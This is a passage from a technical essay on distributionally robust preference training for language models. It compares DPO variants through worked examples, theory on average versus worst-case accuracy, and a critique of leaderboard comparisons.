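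TPO's label-flipping opponent covers this group only if its radius is at least 0.3, but Jian and Yang's leaderboard runs use radii between 0 and 0.05. A radius of 0.3 reduces the target margin to 0.85, which lowers the new group's loss from 0.727 to 0.611 but raises the loss on the original labels from 0.127 to 0.357. The new group's preference accuracy stays at 70%.

### New groups beyond the old ones

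Some researchers have tried to extend the set past the mixtures. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, analyse a proposal by Krueger and colleagues from 2020, known as risk extrapolation. The weights on the groups still sum to 1, but each may go as low as −α. The worst case puts −α on every group except the one with the highest loss, which gives an objective of

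highest group loss + α · (sum of the gaps between the highest loss and each group's loss)

For losses of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.62 and α = 0.5, the objective is 0.62 + 0.5 × (0.22 + 0.07) = 0.765. The rationale is that a loss that rises from one group to another may keep rising further along the same line. But the developer can lower the objective by making the best-served group worse off. If that group's loss rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the objective falls to 0.69, although no group is better off.

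For one prompt about wine stains, 60% of people in one office prefer the short answer, as do 70% in another office of the same size. The model can't distinguish between the offices. Mixtures of the two cover shares from 60% to 70%. With α = 0.5, the lowest share in the set is 1.5 × 60% − 0.5 × 70% = 55%. The table gives the best margin for each set and the resulting loss for two unseen groups: a school where 35% prefer the short answer and a law firm where 80% do.

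| Training objective | Shares covered | Margin | Loss for the school (35%) | Loss for the law firm (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 65% only | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Worst mixture | 60–70% | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Extrapolation, α = 0.5 | 55–75% | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Extrapolation, α = 2.5 | 35–95% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Robust training helps the school even when the school lies outside the set, because the school differs from the average in the same direction as the office with the higher loss. The law firm differs in the opposite direction, so every step towards robustness raises its loss. A developer who expects a robust objective to help an unseen group is therefore assuming that the group will differ from the average in the same direction as the training group with the higher loss, which the training data alone can't confirm.

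Rosenfeld and colleagues also question whether average-loss training is as weak as this literature assumes. They study a repeated game in which the developer picks a model, an opponent picks a mixture of the known groups, and the developer then sees the resulting loss. The developer's regret is the total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, no method can keep the regret after t rounds below the order of log t, and refitting the model to the average loss over all the mixtures seen so far achieves that order. The lower bound also grows with the disagreement between groups, measured by how steep a loss the opponent can force on any model.

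Negative weights make the game much harder. Subtracting one convex loss from another can leave a function with several local minima, and Rosenfeld and colleagues give an example in which the opponent can keep the average regret per round from ever reaching zero. If the opponent must fix its choices in advance, the developer can drive the average regret to zero, but this is NP-hard. Ignoring computing time, the best possible regret over T rounds is of order √T, and average-loss training with some random noise achieves it.

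This result strongly favours average-loss training for a developer who will meet many populations and can learn from each one. It matters less for a single launch, because the long-run average can be good even if the cleaners have a bad first month. Rosenfeld and colleagues offer their game as a supplement to the one-round worst case. The result also depends on strongly convex losses, which large neural networks don't have.

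Another approach assumes that groups are independent random draws from a larger population of groups. A developer can then keep k groups out of training and measure the loss on each. The chance that one more group has a higher loss than all k is at most 1/(k + 1), which is 17% for 5 groups and 5% for 19. This bound holds for any model, whether or not its training was robust. Quantile risk minimization, which Eastwood and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses this kind of assumption in training by minimising a high quantile of the loss across groups. The weakness of the bound is the assumption of random draws, because annotators come from places where companies find it easy to hire them, while users may come from anywhere.

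### From a low loss to few errors

A pair that the model orders wrongly has a margin of 0 or less and therefore a loss of at least log 2 = 0.693. If a share e of the pairs is wrong, the mean loss is at least 0.693e, so

error ≤ loss / log 2

A loss of 0.2 allows an error of up to 29%, and a loss of 0.62 allows 89%. To guarantee an error below 10%, the loss has to be below 0.07.

The bound is tight only in unusual cases, such as a model that gets 71% of pairs right with huge margins and the rest wrong with tiny ones. It is usually loose, and label-flipping objectives make it looser. With a label radius of 0.05, the lowest worst-case loss that any model can reach is 0.199, because the objective penalises margins above 2.94. A model that reaches this loss orders at most 5% of pairs wrongly on any distribution that this opponent can choose, while the bound allows 29%.

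A model with a lower loss can still make more errors. A model with a margin of 0.1 on every pair has a loss of 0.64 and no errors. A second model with a margin of 3 on 80% of the pairs and −1 on the other 20% has a loss of 0.30 and an error rate of 20%. Worst-case training on the loss would favour the second model, even for a group inside the ambiguity set. Testing preference accuracy directly on the group avoids this problem.

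### From ordering pairs to writing responses

Users see what a model writes, not how it ranks two responses written by someone else, and the evidence on what models write is less favorable to methods built on DPO. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measures ranking accuracy, defined as how often a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Preference accuracy under DPO instead depends on how far training has moved each probability from the reference model.

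Suppose annotators compare two one-line answers about the stain, "use salt" and "use white wine", and prefer salt. The reference model gives them log-probabilities of −40 and −10. Training raises the first by 12 and lowers the second by 8, to −28 and −18. With β = 0.1 the margin is 2, so the pair counts as correct in preference accuracy. But the model is still about 22,000 times as likely to write "use white wine" as "use salt". The loss on this pair is 0.127, and training would have to bring it below 0.049 to make "use salt" the more likely answer.

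Chen and colleagues found ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets for widely used models of the time, including Llama 2 7B Chat and Zephyr 7B DPO. Even perfect training would not always reach 100%, because it multiplies the reference model's odds in favour of a response by (a / (1 − a))^(1/β), where a is the share of people who prefer that response. With a = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 4,800, so the ranking stays wrong if the reference model favours the other response by more than that. The actual models fell far short of this ideal. On one validation set, Zephyr reached 54% after a correction for length, compared with a median estimate of 98% for perfect training. When Chen and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO, fewer than 10% of the initially wrong orderings had been corrected by the time validation loss was lowest.

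Chen and colleagues also compared ranking accuracy with win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge, here GPT-4, prefers the model's own response to a competitor's. They used 500 responses to prompts from the training data. Both measures rose early in training. As the model's weights moved further from the reference model's, the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margins too far damages the writing ability the model acquired in pre-training. If they are right, a robust method that limits margins could raise the win rate simply by keeping the model close to its reference, even without a distribution shift.

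These experiments used small, old models, and the win rates come from only one of them. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) later made a theoretical argument that does not depend on the model. They set two conditions for evaluating a model that writes responses. First, if the model always writes one response and its competitor always writes another, the score must rise with the probability that people prefer the model's response. Second, the score must weight prompts and responses by how often they occur, including how often the model writes each response. They prove that only win rate, or a version of it that rescales the preference probabilities, meets both conditions. Ranking accuracy on a fixed dataset fails the second.

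For example, suppose a model writes the short stain answer 8% of the time, the long one 2% of the time, and "throw the shirt away" 90% of the time. It ranks the short and long answers correctly, so its accuracy is 100%. Suppose also that people prefer the short answer to the long one with probability 0.88, and prefer "throw the shirt away" to the long one with probability 0.05. Against a competitor that always writes the long answer, the model's win rate is 0.08 × 0.88 + 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or about 13%.

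Zhang and Ranganath report that methods which optimise win rate directly do worse than the theory suggests because the optimisation is difficult, so win rate is not necessarily the best training objective. A win rate also depends on whose prompts and preferences are used to measure it. A win rate from a general-purpose judge on general prompts shows how well a model serves the cleaners only if the prompts and the judge's preferences are similar to theirs.

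### Groups that want opposite things

Even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, disagreement between groups limits the worst-group accuracy that worst-case training can achieve. Suppose two groups see the same prompts and responses but disagree on every pair, and the prompts don't show which group is asking. Each pair the model orders correctly for one group is then wrong for the other, so the two accuracies add up to 100% and the lower one cannot exceed 50%. If the groups disagree on only 30% of the pairs, the limit rises to 85%, because the model can get the other 70% right for both groups and split the disputed pairs evenly between them. A worst-group accuracy of 84% would then be close to the best possible, though it would be mediocre if the groups agreed on everything.

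On the disputed pairs, the minimax solution is indifferent between the short and long answers, as it was for the office workers and students, whatever the sizes of the groups. Average-loss training favoured the office workers' short answer by a margin of 2.2. Whether indifference helps the cleaners depends on which answer they prefer. If they all prefer the short answer, their loss is 0.105 under average-loss training and 0.693 under worst-case training. If they all prefer the long one, the losses are 2.303 and 0.693. Average-loss training gives the lower loss when more than 73% of them prefer the short answer. A developer who thinks both extremes equally likely should choose the worst-case objective, which has an expected loss of 0.693, against 1.204 for average-loss training. A developer who expects most new groups to resemble the majority should choose average-loss training.

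A margin of 0 leaves the odds between the two answers where the reference model had them, which may be far from even. If the reference model wrote the long answer a hundred times as often as the short one, the trained model still does, and the students get the answer they want because the reference model already produced it more often before training on the preference data.

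## Can an average score reveal the worst case?

An average score can reveal the worst case for one combination of loss and ambiguity set. The loss is the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a preference pair that the model orders wrongly and 0 for a pair it orders correctly, so its average is the error rate, or 1 minus preference accuracy. The ambiguity set is a ball around the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels, with distance measured by an f-divergence, a family that includes KL divergence and the restricted form of total variation. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, prove that the worst-case error over such a ball rises with the ordinary error, so a model with higher average accuracy than another on the training distribution also has worst-case accuracy at least as high.

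### Why the ranking cannot change

An f-divergence of Q from P is the average of f(Q(z)/P(z)) over P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL divergence, and f(t) = |t − 1|/2 gives restricted total variation.

1. Suppose the model orders a share e of the pairs wrongly. If the opponent gives different weights to two equally common wrong pairs, replacing both weights with their mean leaves the expected error the same. Because f is convex, it also doesn't increase the divergence. The same is true of correct pairs. The opponent therefore loses nothing by choosing a single number, the new share of wrong pairs e′.
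2. The radius now only limits how far e′ can be from e. For KL divergence the limit is e′ log(e′/e) + (1 − e′) log[(1 − e′)/(1 − e)] ≤ radius. Write W(e) for the largest e′ that satisfies it.
3. Take a second model with a higher error d. If d is at least W(e), its worst case is higher still, because the opponent can always add some errors. If d lies between e and W(e), it is closer to W(e) than e is. Moving from d to W(e) uses only part of the radius, and the opponent can spend the rest on further errors. Either way, W(d) is greater than W(e).

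The exception is a tie at 100% error, which happens when the radius is large enough for the opponent to put all the weight on wrong pairs for both models.

Within a KL radius of 0.1, two models with average errors of 15% and 20% have worst-case errors of about 33% and 40%. Within a total variation radius of 0.1, their worst-case errors are 25% and 30%. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) proves a similar result for the worst fraction α of the data, where a model with average error e has an error of e/α, up to a maximum of 100%. The two models have errors of 30% and 40% on the worst half of the data, and both have errors of 100% on the worst tenth.

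Hu and colleagues conclude that a developer who tunes a setting by its worst-case error in such a ball will choose the setting with the lowest ordinary error. The same would be true of tuning the temperature in KLDPO. If the goal is worst-case accuracy in a KL ball, average accuracy on held-out examples is the right thing to measure, apart from sampling error.

Robust methods train on a smooth loss instead of the 0–1 loss, but Hu and colleagues show that average-loss training with some steeper loss could still reach any solution that robust training over the dataset reaches. For KLDPO with τ = 1, the steeper loss is e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. In the wine stain example, with 90% office workers and 10% students, the average of this loss is 0.9e⁻ᵐ + 0.1eᵐ. This average is lowest at a margin of 1.10, the same margin KLDPO reached. The steeper loss shrinks the margin, but the majority's answer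 still ranks first.

### Where the equivalence fails

The proof requires a loss with only two values. Accuracy can take a third, because the definition in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives half credit for a tie. A model with a margin of 0 on every pair then has an accuracy of 50% on every distribution. A model with an accuracy of 60% and no ties has a better average but a lower worst case, since its accuracy can drop to 40% in a total variation ball of radius 0.2.

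A more important failure occurs when the opponent can change only the proportions of groups. Hu and colleagues explain that their theorem depends on the opponent's freedom to weight each pair separately. An opponent limited to groups can't give more weight to a group's wrong pairs without also giving more weight to its correct ones.

Suppose one group supplies 90% of the pairs and another supplies 10%. Model A is 90% accurate on the large group and 50% accurate on the small one, while model B is 84% accurate on the large group and 80% accurate on the small one.

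| What the opponent may change | Accuracy of model A | Accuracy of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (average accuracy) | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| The weight of any pair, KL radius 0.1 | 68.5% | 65.2% |
| Group proportions, KL radius 0.1 | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Group proportions, no limit | 50.0% | 80.0% |

Model B overtakes model A once the small group makes up more than a sixth of the population. The average alone does not show this, because a model that averages 86% could have any accuracy from 0% to 100% on a group that supplies a tenth of the data.

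For small shifts in group proportions, Hu and colleagues give a formula for how far the worst-case error exceeds the average. They measure the shift with the Pearson divergence, for which f(t) = (t − 1)². The worst-case error is then the ordinary error plus √radius times the standard deviation of the group errors, weighted by group size. That standard deviation is 12 percentage points for model A and 1.2 for model B. The two models have the same worst-case error at a radius of about 0.05, which again corresponds to the small group making up one sixth of the total.

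Their experiments contain many such reversals. On Adult, a dataset of census records, ordinary training had an error of 15.3%, which rose to 30.4% under the worst change in class proportions allowed. Training for changes in class proportions had an ordinary error of 18.7% and a worst-case error of 19.1%. Robust training with a separate weight for each example nearly matched ordinary training, at 15.4% and 30.4%. Across 12 comparisons on eight datasets, the group-based method had a higher ordinary error and a lower worst-case error than ordinary training in 10. These were linear classifiers, so the size of the trade-off may not carry over to language models.

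A shift limited to prompts works the same way, with each prompt as a small group. Suppose half the pairs concern wine and half concern candle wax. One model has an error of 5% on wine and 25% on wax, and another has 20% on both. The first has the lower average, 15%, but the second is better when everyone asks about wax. If each prompt occurs only once in the dataset, however, reweighting prompts is the same as reweighting single pairs, and the equivalence between average and worst-case error holds again on that dataset.

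Even where the theorem holds, the average must be taken over the training distribution. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) similarly argues that a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark may be misleading if the benchmark uses different prompts or responses from those in RLHF, where the model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts.

Wasserstein balls break the equivalence differently, because the opponent can turn correct pairs into wrong ones by changing the text. Suppose one model orders 15% of pairs wrongly and a small rewording would reverse its correct choice on another 20%. For a second model, the figures are 20% and 5%. If the opponent may reword every prompt slightly, the error rates become 35% and 25%, so the model with the better average does worse. Average accuracy doesn't show how easily a change in wording would reverse a model's correct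 choices.

The equivalence also fails for the DPO loss, which takes many values. In the earlier comparison, a model with margins of 3 and −1 had a mean loss of 0.30, compared with 0.64 for a model with a margin of 0.1 on every pair. With a total variation radius of 0.3, the opponent can raise the share of pairs with a margin of −1 from 20% to 50%. The first model's mean loss then rises to 0.68, while the second's stays at 0.64. Supporting a claim about worst-case loss therefore requires measuring loss under reweighting, even for a plain KL or total variation ball.

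### Do the two kinds of accuracy rise together?

A defender of averages could reply that these counterexamples are rare in practice. The best evidence for this comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers. They tested each model on new data from its training distribution and on data from a different distribution, then plotted one accuracy against the other. Before fitting a line, they transformed both accuracies with the probit function (the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution), which spreads out values near 0% and 100%.

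For CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, and a second test set built in nearly the same way, the line explained 99.5% of the variance across 1,060 models. For satellite images, Miller and colleagues measured accuracy outside the training distribution on the worst-performing region of the world, using images from later years than the training data. The line still explained 98.4% of the variance across 162 models, so average accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy very well there.

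A line that closely fits a wide range of models can still be useless for comparing two similar ones. Suppose accuracies on the new distribution have a standard deviation of 10 points across models, and the line explains 98% of the variance. The remaining scatter has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so a model with a one-point lead in average accuracy could easily be less accurate on the new distribution. The models Miller and colleagues studied also varied mainly in architecture, tuning, amount of data and training time. A group-robust objective is meant to change the relationship between the average and the worst group, and they leave open whether such interventions can improve on ordinary training.

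They also found exceptions. On the tumour dataset, which tests models on slides from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% on the new one. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) used this dataset to retrain only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, with different random seeds and for one to ten passes through the data. Within most of the networks, more passes raised accuracy slightly on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The decline was much clearer in a second set of models, trained with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

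When Teney and colleagues plotted only the ordinary models with a fixed number of training passes and pooled all ten networks, the decline vanished. They conclude that earlier studies missed inverse relationships because they sampled too narrow a range of models. They also found inverse relationships, to some extent, on four of five other datasets. Where the relationship is inverse, a developer who keeps the version with the best average on held-out examples will systematically discard the versions that do best elsewhere.

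Poor worst-case performance usually comes from a feature that predicts the label in one population and misleads in another, and preference data can contain such features. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) analyses rewards that depend on two qualities of a response, such as truthfulness and instruction following. If the two are jointly normal with correlation ρ, they favour different responses in a share ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, which is only 14% at ρ = 0.9.

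Suppose people care only about truthfulness. A model that scores only instruction following gets 86% of those pairs right, while a model that scores truthfulness but makes random mistakes on 15% of pairs gets 85%. In a population where the two qualities are uncorrelated, the first model drops to 50% and the second stays at 85%. People want the same thing in both populations, but the responses they compare are different.

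Wrong labels can have a similar effect. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained over 400 classifiers on satellite images in which the region was correlated with the label. When label noise was heavy and the models trained long enough to fit every label, those with higher accuracy on the training distribution tended to have lower accuracy outside it. The relationship was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker when the models did not fit all the noisy labels, for example because training stopped early.

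A model can memorise a wrong label only by using features that are irrelevant to the task. Sanyal and colleagues prove that these features can do great damage if a shift moves many of them against the model at once. If each feature lowers the score by 0.02, ten lower it by 0.2, but a hundred lower it by 2, which is enough to overturn a margin of 1. In their linear simulation, more data made the problem worse because it contained more wrong labels to memorise. KLDPO tends to give mislabelled pairs extra weight, so it may be more exposed to this problem than DPO, though the experiments did not test preference learning.

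### Tests on language models

Recent evidence from language models is mixed. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) finds that loss on the training distribution predicts loss on other text (code) better than geometric measures of the model's internal representations do. This supports using averages, but the geometric measures are fairly weak competitors, and the result covers only a change in the text being predicted. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the gap between performance on the training distribution and on other data follows different patterns on the BOSS benchmark, including straight lines, bent lines and V shapes.

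Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, ran a more demanding test. They fine-tuned models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on at most 128 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At many points during training, they measured accuracy on the training task and on seven outside datasets. They then subtracted the accuracy predicted from training-task accuracy from the measured accuracy on each outside dataset, and checked whether the remainders rose and fell together.

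Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in how models scored across outside datasets. Scores on two of these datasets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another, and the correlations were no more consistent in larger models. After training on the SNLI dataset, the largest OPT model scored 96.1% on new SNLI examples and the largest OLMo2 model scored 98.0%. OPT was slightly ahead on the outside dataset MNLI, with 86.0% against 84.1%. But on PAWS, which tests paraphrases, OPT scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, while OLMo2 scored 69.6%. Even a score on one unfamiliar population may therefore be a poor guide to the score on another. The study covered a single task with small training sets, and the researchers could not rule out that the models had seen some test data during pretraining.

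### When people prefer something else

Accuracy in one population is the least reliable guide to accuracy in another when the correct label for the same input changes. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) compared 22 algorithms on census and traffic data, with 200 settings for each. Accuracy in the old population explained 75% to 84% of the variance in the new one when the accuracy drop came mostly from changes in the inputs. It explained only 4% to 51% in five cases where the drop came mostly from changes in the label given the input. An extended version of the study, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), found that robust methods did no better than ordinary ones across 172 pairs of populations. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

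Liu and colleagues expect label changes to be rarer in vision and language, because a picture or a text usually contains most of what one needs to label it. For example, anyone would label a photograph of a dog as a dog. Liu and colleagues suspect that most of the label changes in their census data come from variables missing from the data. Preference pairs are text, but they often have a missing variable too, because the label also depends on who is choosing and the text often doesn't reveal that. A preference shift is therefore a label change caused by a missing variable.

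Suppose 90% of people in the training population prefer the short answer to prompts like the one about the wine stain, and a model favours the short answer on a share u of these prompts. Its accuracy is 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u), or 0.1 + 0.8u. In a new population where only 35% prefer the short answer, its accuracy is 0.65 − 0.3u. A model with u = 0.9 scores 82% in the old population and 38% in the new one, while a model with u = 0.6 scores 58% and 47%. Across models that differ only in u, the correlation between old and new accuracy is exactly −1. If the new population is evenly split, every model scores 50% there and the old average has no predictive value.

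Real datasets also contain pairs on which everyone agrees, and a more capable model gets more of these right in both populations. If half the pairs are like this, a 10-point gain on them adds 5 points to the average in each population. A plot of many models of different sizes can therefore show a strong positive correlation between the two populations' scores, even though among models of equal ability, those that score higher in one population score lower in the other because they follow different preferences. Papers on robust preference learning usually compare two versions of the same base model, trained on the same pairs with different objectives. The two versions are likely to have similar abilities, so how each resolves the disagreements may matter more than the general trend.

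## What do gains on general capability benchmarks show?

Xu and colleagues trained Llama models with DPO and with their own robust methods, as did Jian and Yang. Both groups compared the results on version 2 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The largest gain is in mathematics, where an 8-billion-parameter model scored 3% after DPO and 22% after KLDPO. But the same base model scored 19.5% after DPO in Jian and Yang's experiment, so the gap may be due more to a bad DPO run than to robustness.

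### Two sets of leaderboard results

The leaderboard has six tests with 39 subtasks in total. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. MATH contains hard competition problems in seven areas. BBH has 24 reasoning tasks, such as working out dates, and MuSR tests whether the model can solve murder mysteries, keep track of objects and assign people to teams. GPQA tests scientific knowledge, and MMLU-Pro tests general academic knowledge.

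For training data, Xu and colleagues took prompts from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, and had the model write ten responses to each. ArmoRM, a reward model that rates 19 qualities of a response and combines them into one score, then scored the responses. The highest-scoring response became the preferred one and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Jian and Yang also labelled their pairs with ArmoRM, but took the prompts from UltraFeedback, another public dataset. In both experiments a single reward model supplied every label, so the training data contain no disagreement between people.

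The table shows percentage scores for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. KLDPO uses a temperature of 0.01, and TPO uses a label radius of 0.005.

| Test | DPO, HelpSteer2 | KLDPO, HelpSteer2 | DPO, UltraFeedback | TPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 62 | 75 | 75.4 | 79.6 |
| BBH | 50 | 51 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| MATH | 3 | 22 | 19.5 | 20.7 |
| GPQA | 29 | 31 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| MuSR | 44 | 36 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
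| MMLU-Pro | 33 | 37 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Mean of the six | 36.8 | 42.0 | 41.8 | 43.0 |

In the HelpSteer2 experiment, IFEval and MATH account for the whole net gain. Together they rise by 32 points, while the other four tests lose a combined 1 point. KLDPO beats DPO on 22 of the 39 subtasks, trails on 13 and ties on 4. On the 24 BBH subtasks, it wins 11 and loses 10. The 8-point drop on MuSR comes mostly from the questions about objects, where the score falls from 40% to 26%, and team assignment, where it falls from 35% to 28%.

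The smaller models show a similar pattern. With the better of the reported temperatures, KLDPO raises the IFEval score from 48% to 56% for the 1B model and from 55% to 74% for the 3B model. The MATH score stays at 8% for the 1B model and rises from 8% to 19% for the 3B model.

TPO's gains over DPO are much smaller. At 8B the mean rises by 1.2 points, and more than half of that comes from IFEval. IFEval has about 500 prompts, so a score near 77% has a standard error of almost 2 points, and TPO's lead of 4.2 points could be partly luck. That lead is also the largest from three reported settings, and the other two lead DPO by 2.2 and 2.1 points. Jian and Yang report one score per setting, with no spread across training runs.

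### Damage avoided or robustness gained?

Xu and colleagues call KLDPO's performance on mathematics exceptional, but their 8B DPO baseline is at least as unusual. It scores 3% on MATH, while their 1B and 3B models both score 8% after DPO. On the pre-algebra subtask, the 8B model scores 5% after DPO and 41% after KLDPO. After KLDPO, it is within 3 points of Jian and Yang's ordinary DPO model on all six tests.

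The simplest reading is that DPO on HelpSteer2 damaged the model and KLDPO mostly didn't. One can split the gain into two parts:

KLDPO score − DPO score = (KLDPO score − starting score) + (starting score − DPO score)

The starting score is the Llama model's score before any preference training. The first bracket is the capability KLDPO added, and the second is the damage it avoided. Neither paper's leaderboard table includes the starting score, so the size of each bracket is unknown.

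If the 8B model had started with the scores of Jian and Yang's DPO model, 16.5 of the 19 points gained on MATH would be damage avoided and 2.5 would be capability added. On IFEval, the whole 13-point gain would be damage avoided. This estimate is rough because Jian and Yang's DPO run may itself have raised or lowered the scores.

The 3B model fits this reading less well. It scores 74% on IFEval after KLDPO training, compared with 61.5% for Jian and Yang's DPO model and 65.6% for their best TPO model. Either KLDPO improved the model's instruction following, or all the training runs on UltraFeedback damaged it.

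The damage may come from the training settings. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.01 in their Llama experiments, whereas Jian and Yang used 0.1. To reach a margin of 2, training must move the two responses' log-probabilities apart by 200 at β = 0.01, but only by 20 at β = 0.1. DPO keeps increasing a pair's margin until it is large, so a small β lets the model move a long way from where it started. The two experiments also differ in prompts, learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data, so β is only one possible cause.

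KLDPO might limit this movement for reasons unrelated to distribution shift. All pairs start with the same loss, and so with the same weight. Suppose training moves one pair's log-probabilities apart by 10 in the right direction. At β = 0.01, this raises the pair's margin to 0.1 and lowers its loss by about 0.05. At τ = 0.01, a pair that hasn't moved then gets about 130 times as much weight. KLDPO therefore gives a pair little weight after a small improvement, while DPO would keep training on it for much longer. The weights still sum to 1, so the total movement may not be smaller. Checking this would require measuring the distance from the starting model.

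The 8B model's IFEval score fell from 62% to 53% between the second and fourth passes of DPO training through the data, which also suggests that DPO damages the model. Xu and colleagues compare KLDPO with the DPO model from the second pass, where early stopping would end the run, so they did not pick the weaker baseline. But given how fast the score fell afterwards, it may already have fallen before the second pass.

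Which scores changed also matters, because in the leaderboard's standard setup the model writes out its answer only on IFEval and MATH. On the other four tests, the software compares the probabilities the model gives to a list of options. A model that has learned to ramble, or to end without a clearly marked answer, can therefore fail the two written tests without having lost any knowledge. That would explain how the DPO model scored 3% on MATH but 33% on MMLU-Pro, only 4 points behind KLDPO. Reading a few dozen of its MATH answers would probably show whether this explanation is right.

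Three comparisons would separate damage avoided from robustness gained:

1. Score the original Llama model with the same software. If it gets 22% or more on MATH, KLDPO added nothing there.
2. Train DPO with larger values of β until it ends up as far from the original model as KLDPO does. If the gap closes, restraint explains it and the worst-case weights are incidental.
3. Test both models on preference pairs at increasing distances from the training data. Robustness predicts that KLDPO's lead grows with the distance, at least within the ambiguity set.

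The first is cheap, since it requires no training at all.

### What the scores are good for

Leaderboard scores are useful for checking whether a worst-case objective reduces performance in mathematics or instruction following. Jian and Yang mostly use them this way, and conclude that TPO largely preserves general capabilities. They also suggest that TPO can improve generalization to other tasks, a stronger claim that rests mainly on IFEval.

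For the weaker claim, a developer could decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. If the limit is 2 points on any test, TPO passes at all three model sizes and all the reported radii. Its largest loss is 1.3 points, on MATH with the 3B model. KLDPO fails on the 8B model because it loses 8 points on MuSR, although a developer might accept that loss for the 19 points it gains on MATH.

The tests also differ a great deal from the training data. A competition problem in number theory doesn't look much like a typical request to an assistant, so a model that can still solve such problems after preference training is robust in an everyday sense. If DPO at some setting ruins a model's mathematical ability and KLDPO at the same setting doesn't, that is a good practical reason to prefer KLDPO, whatever the mechanism, but a weaker reason to believe the theory behind it.

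### Why they say little about the worst case

The leaderboard does not measure how well a model serves the varied users whom Xu and colleagues set out to protect. IFEval uses a program to check word count, and a problem in MATH has the same answer for an office worker, a chemistry student and a professional cleaner. Two models that differ only in whether they give short or long answers about wine stains get the same score, even though one of them may never give the chemistry students an answer that suits them.

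Xu and colleagues describe the six tests as reward objectives distinct from the one in training. One can take this literally and turn a multiple-choice question into preference pairs, in which everyone prefers the right option to each wrong one. The distribution of these pairs lies outside the ambiguity set for KLDPO as trained, because KLDPO's opponent can only reweight the pairs in HelpSteer2.

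The distributions TPO guards against also exclude the leaderboard questions, because its adversary can change a prompt but must keep the two responses that came with it, and the leaderboard questions come with different responses. WDPO may or may not cover them. The Wasserstein distance between HelpSteer2 and a set of mathematics problems would be finite, but Xu and colleagues do not report it. Without that distance, we can't use a gain on MATH to support a claim about a particular radius, or a loss on MuSR to refute one.

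The papers also do not compare methods by their worst score across the tests, which can rank them differently from the mean. With the 3B model, DPO has a mean of 37.5, and TPO has higher means of 38.0, 37.8 and 38.2 at its three radii. The lowest of the six scores is always MATH, where DPO has 21.4 and TPO is lower at all three radii, with 21.1, 20.1 and 21.0. The differences are small, and the lowest score mainly reflects which test is hardest, so I would not treat this as evidence against TPO.

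A comparison of several robust methods gives a clearer reason for doubt. Jian and Yang trained the 1B model on UltraFeedback with four methods:

| Method | IFEval | Mean of the six tests |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 51.3 | 28.30 |
| WDPO | 47.9 | 28.00 |
| TPO, label radius 0.01 | 53.0 | 28.77 |
| Dr. DPO | 52.1 | 28.95 |

Dr. DPO has the highest leaderboard mean. It gives less weight to the pairs with the highest losses, the opposite of worst-case training. In Jian and Yang's tests with deliberately shifted pairs, it came last on the same base model. Those tests used different training data, and the leaderboard differences are small enough to be noise, but a developer who chose by the leaderboard mean would have picked the method that did worst when the distribution changed.

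WDPO's result also varies between experiments. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the 1B model, WDPO with a coefficient of 0.01 beats DPO on IFEval by 4 points, but in Jian and Yang's it loses by 3.4. Because the direction of the difference changes with the training data and settings, any gain is hard to attribute to the ambiguity set.

### How other papers test their claims

Many papers in this literature, but not all, use general benchmarks. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses training data that mix responses people prefer with synthetic ones from language models. Its method, DoRA, trains a classifier to estimate how likely each response is to come from the human-preferred source. It then multiplies each example's loss by a factor based on these estimates and applies exponential weights like those of KLDPO,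 with the temperature fixed at 1. The factor keeps a strange synthetic example with a high loss from dominating training.

The main test is a win rate, for which GPT-4o compares the model's response with the preferred response in the dataset on dialogue and summarization prompts. For models trained on UltraFeedback, Zhu and colleagues use AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two general benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses. DoRA's effect depends on the method it is added to. It raises the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.7% to 31.3% when added to LIRE, which learns from lists of responses, but lowers it from 18.8% to 18.3% when added to a version of DPO for lists.

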